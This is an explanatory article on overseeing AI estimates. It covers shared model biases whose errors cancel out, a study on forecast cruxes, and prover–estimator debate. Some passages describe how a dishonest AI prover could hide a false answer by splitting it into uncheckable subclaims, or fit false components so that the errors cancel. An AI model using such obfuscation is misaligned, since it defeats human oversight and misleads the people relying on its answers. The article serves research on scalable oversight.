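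The shared errors also follow a pattern that could cause cancellation without any steering. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover typically at about 2 million. Suppose a model's error on the log₁₀ scale is −0.3 times the distance from the crossover, which is within the range Fortuna and Bertalanič found. If the true values to be multiplied are 200 million and 20,000, the model would estimate about 50 million and 80,000. Each number is wrong by a factor of four, but the product is right. A second model with the same bias would give the same numbers and so appear to confirm them. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured whole answers, so applying the pattern to components is an inference, and larger models may differ.

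Real data avoids this problem, and the *OpenEstimate* results suggest that even a handful of charging records might be more accurate than a model's guess. An overseer can compare several runs to decide which component to look up first. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) looked for factual questions that a model's forecasts disagreed on and that could have changed the conclusion. Forecasts with the same conclusion can disagree too. In one of their examples, a model recommends the same bet on oil in two forecasts, but it predicts that demand will keep growing in one and that demand will peak while supply shrinks faster in the other.

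Asking the model in advance where its forecasts would disagree worked badly. For 59 basketball games, the researchers pooled the predicted disagreements with the actual ones they found by comparing forecasts, then grouped equivalent disagreements. Only 13.4 percent of the groups contained both predicted and actual disagreements, compared with 39.2 percent when the researchers shuffled those labels at random. The main forecasts came from small models. Comparing runs can't reveal an error that every run shares, so an overseer should also look up some of the components on which the runs agree.

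### Prover–estimator debate

Some arguments have too many parts for anyone to look them all up. For such cases, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a contest between two AI models in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The contest addresses a weakness in earlier AI debate methods, which let a dishonest model split an easy question into parts that were too hard to check.

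For example, a quick test can show that a large number isn't prime, but finding its factors may be practically impossible. A dishonest model can call the number prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that none contains an actual factor. Its opponent can use the test to show that at least one of these claims is false, but can't identify which.

The new method works roughly like this:

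1. One model, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover claims that this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. A program works out what these imply for the original question. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover gains. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
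5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with larger rewards. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim.

In the example with ten ranges, suppose exactly one contains a factor. The estimator can give each of the ten claims a 10 percent chance of being false. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it can't identify a probability that is far off, and it gains little.

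Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. An honest prover can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, where d is the number of levels of splitting and ρ here measures how sensitive a conclusion is to its subclaims. And for every prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and limits the prover's average reward to

P(the prover's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

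where η is a small margin. Frequent wrong answers therefore earn less than honesty. If training reaches the equilibrium that the theory describes, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- An honest prover can answer every subclaim it uses.
- The argument is stable. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. When two thirds of studies find that a drug works, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do. Only the result about honest provers needs this assumption.
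- Each split has few subclaims, because the estimator's computation grows exponentially with their number.
- The human's final judgments are right.

It also holds only on average over many questions. The definition of stability caused an error in the original main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrected. The paper offers advice for experiments but does not report any.

### Would the debate expose errors that cancel?

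Suppose the prover correctly claims that the region's vehicles use about 500 million kWh a year, and supports this with the three numbers from the distorted estimate. The estimator could give the total a high probability and the vehicle count a low one. Readers would then see that the total is probably right even though the vehicle count used to support it is doubtful.

The rewards give the estimator some incentive to do this. If the estimator gave the vehicle count a 95 percent chance of being right, the prover could challenge that probability as too high and gain when a human looked up the count. A prover that had deliberately fitted the numbers to the total would have the information it needed to choose which subclaim to challenge.

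But the guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it is about whether the prover's final answer is correct, and here the final answer is correct. The theory also assumes that the true answers to the subclaims lead to the true answer to the question. Errors that cancel break this assumption, because the subclaims are false and the conclusion is still true. An error that neither model recognises could also go unnoticed.

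The rewards between rounds are a kind of coherence check, so they also miss errors that offset each other. An estimator that replaces 0.6 and 0.5 with 0.4 and 0.75 still implies a product of 0.3, so it loses no reward on average in that round. It loses reward only if the prover picks one of the two numbers and a later round shows that number was wrong.

To measure how much this matters in practice, researchers could take estimates whose components they know, plant pairs of errors that cancel, and test whether a trained estimator gives the false components lower probabilities than the true ones.
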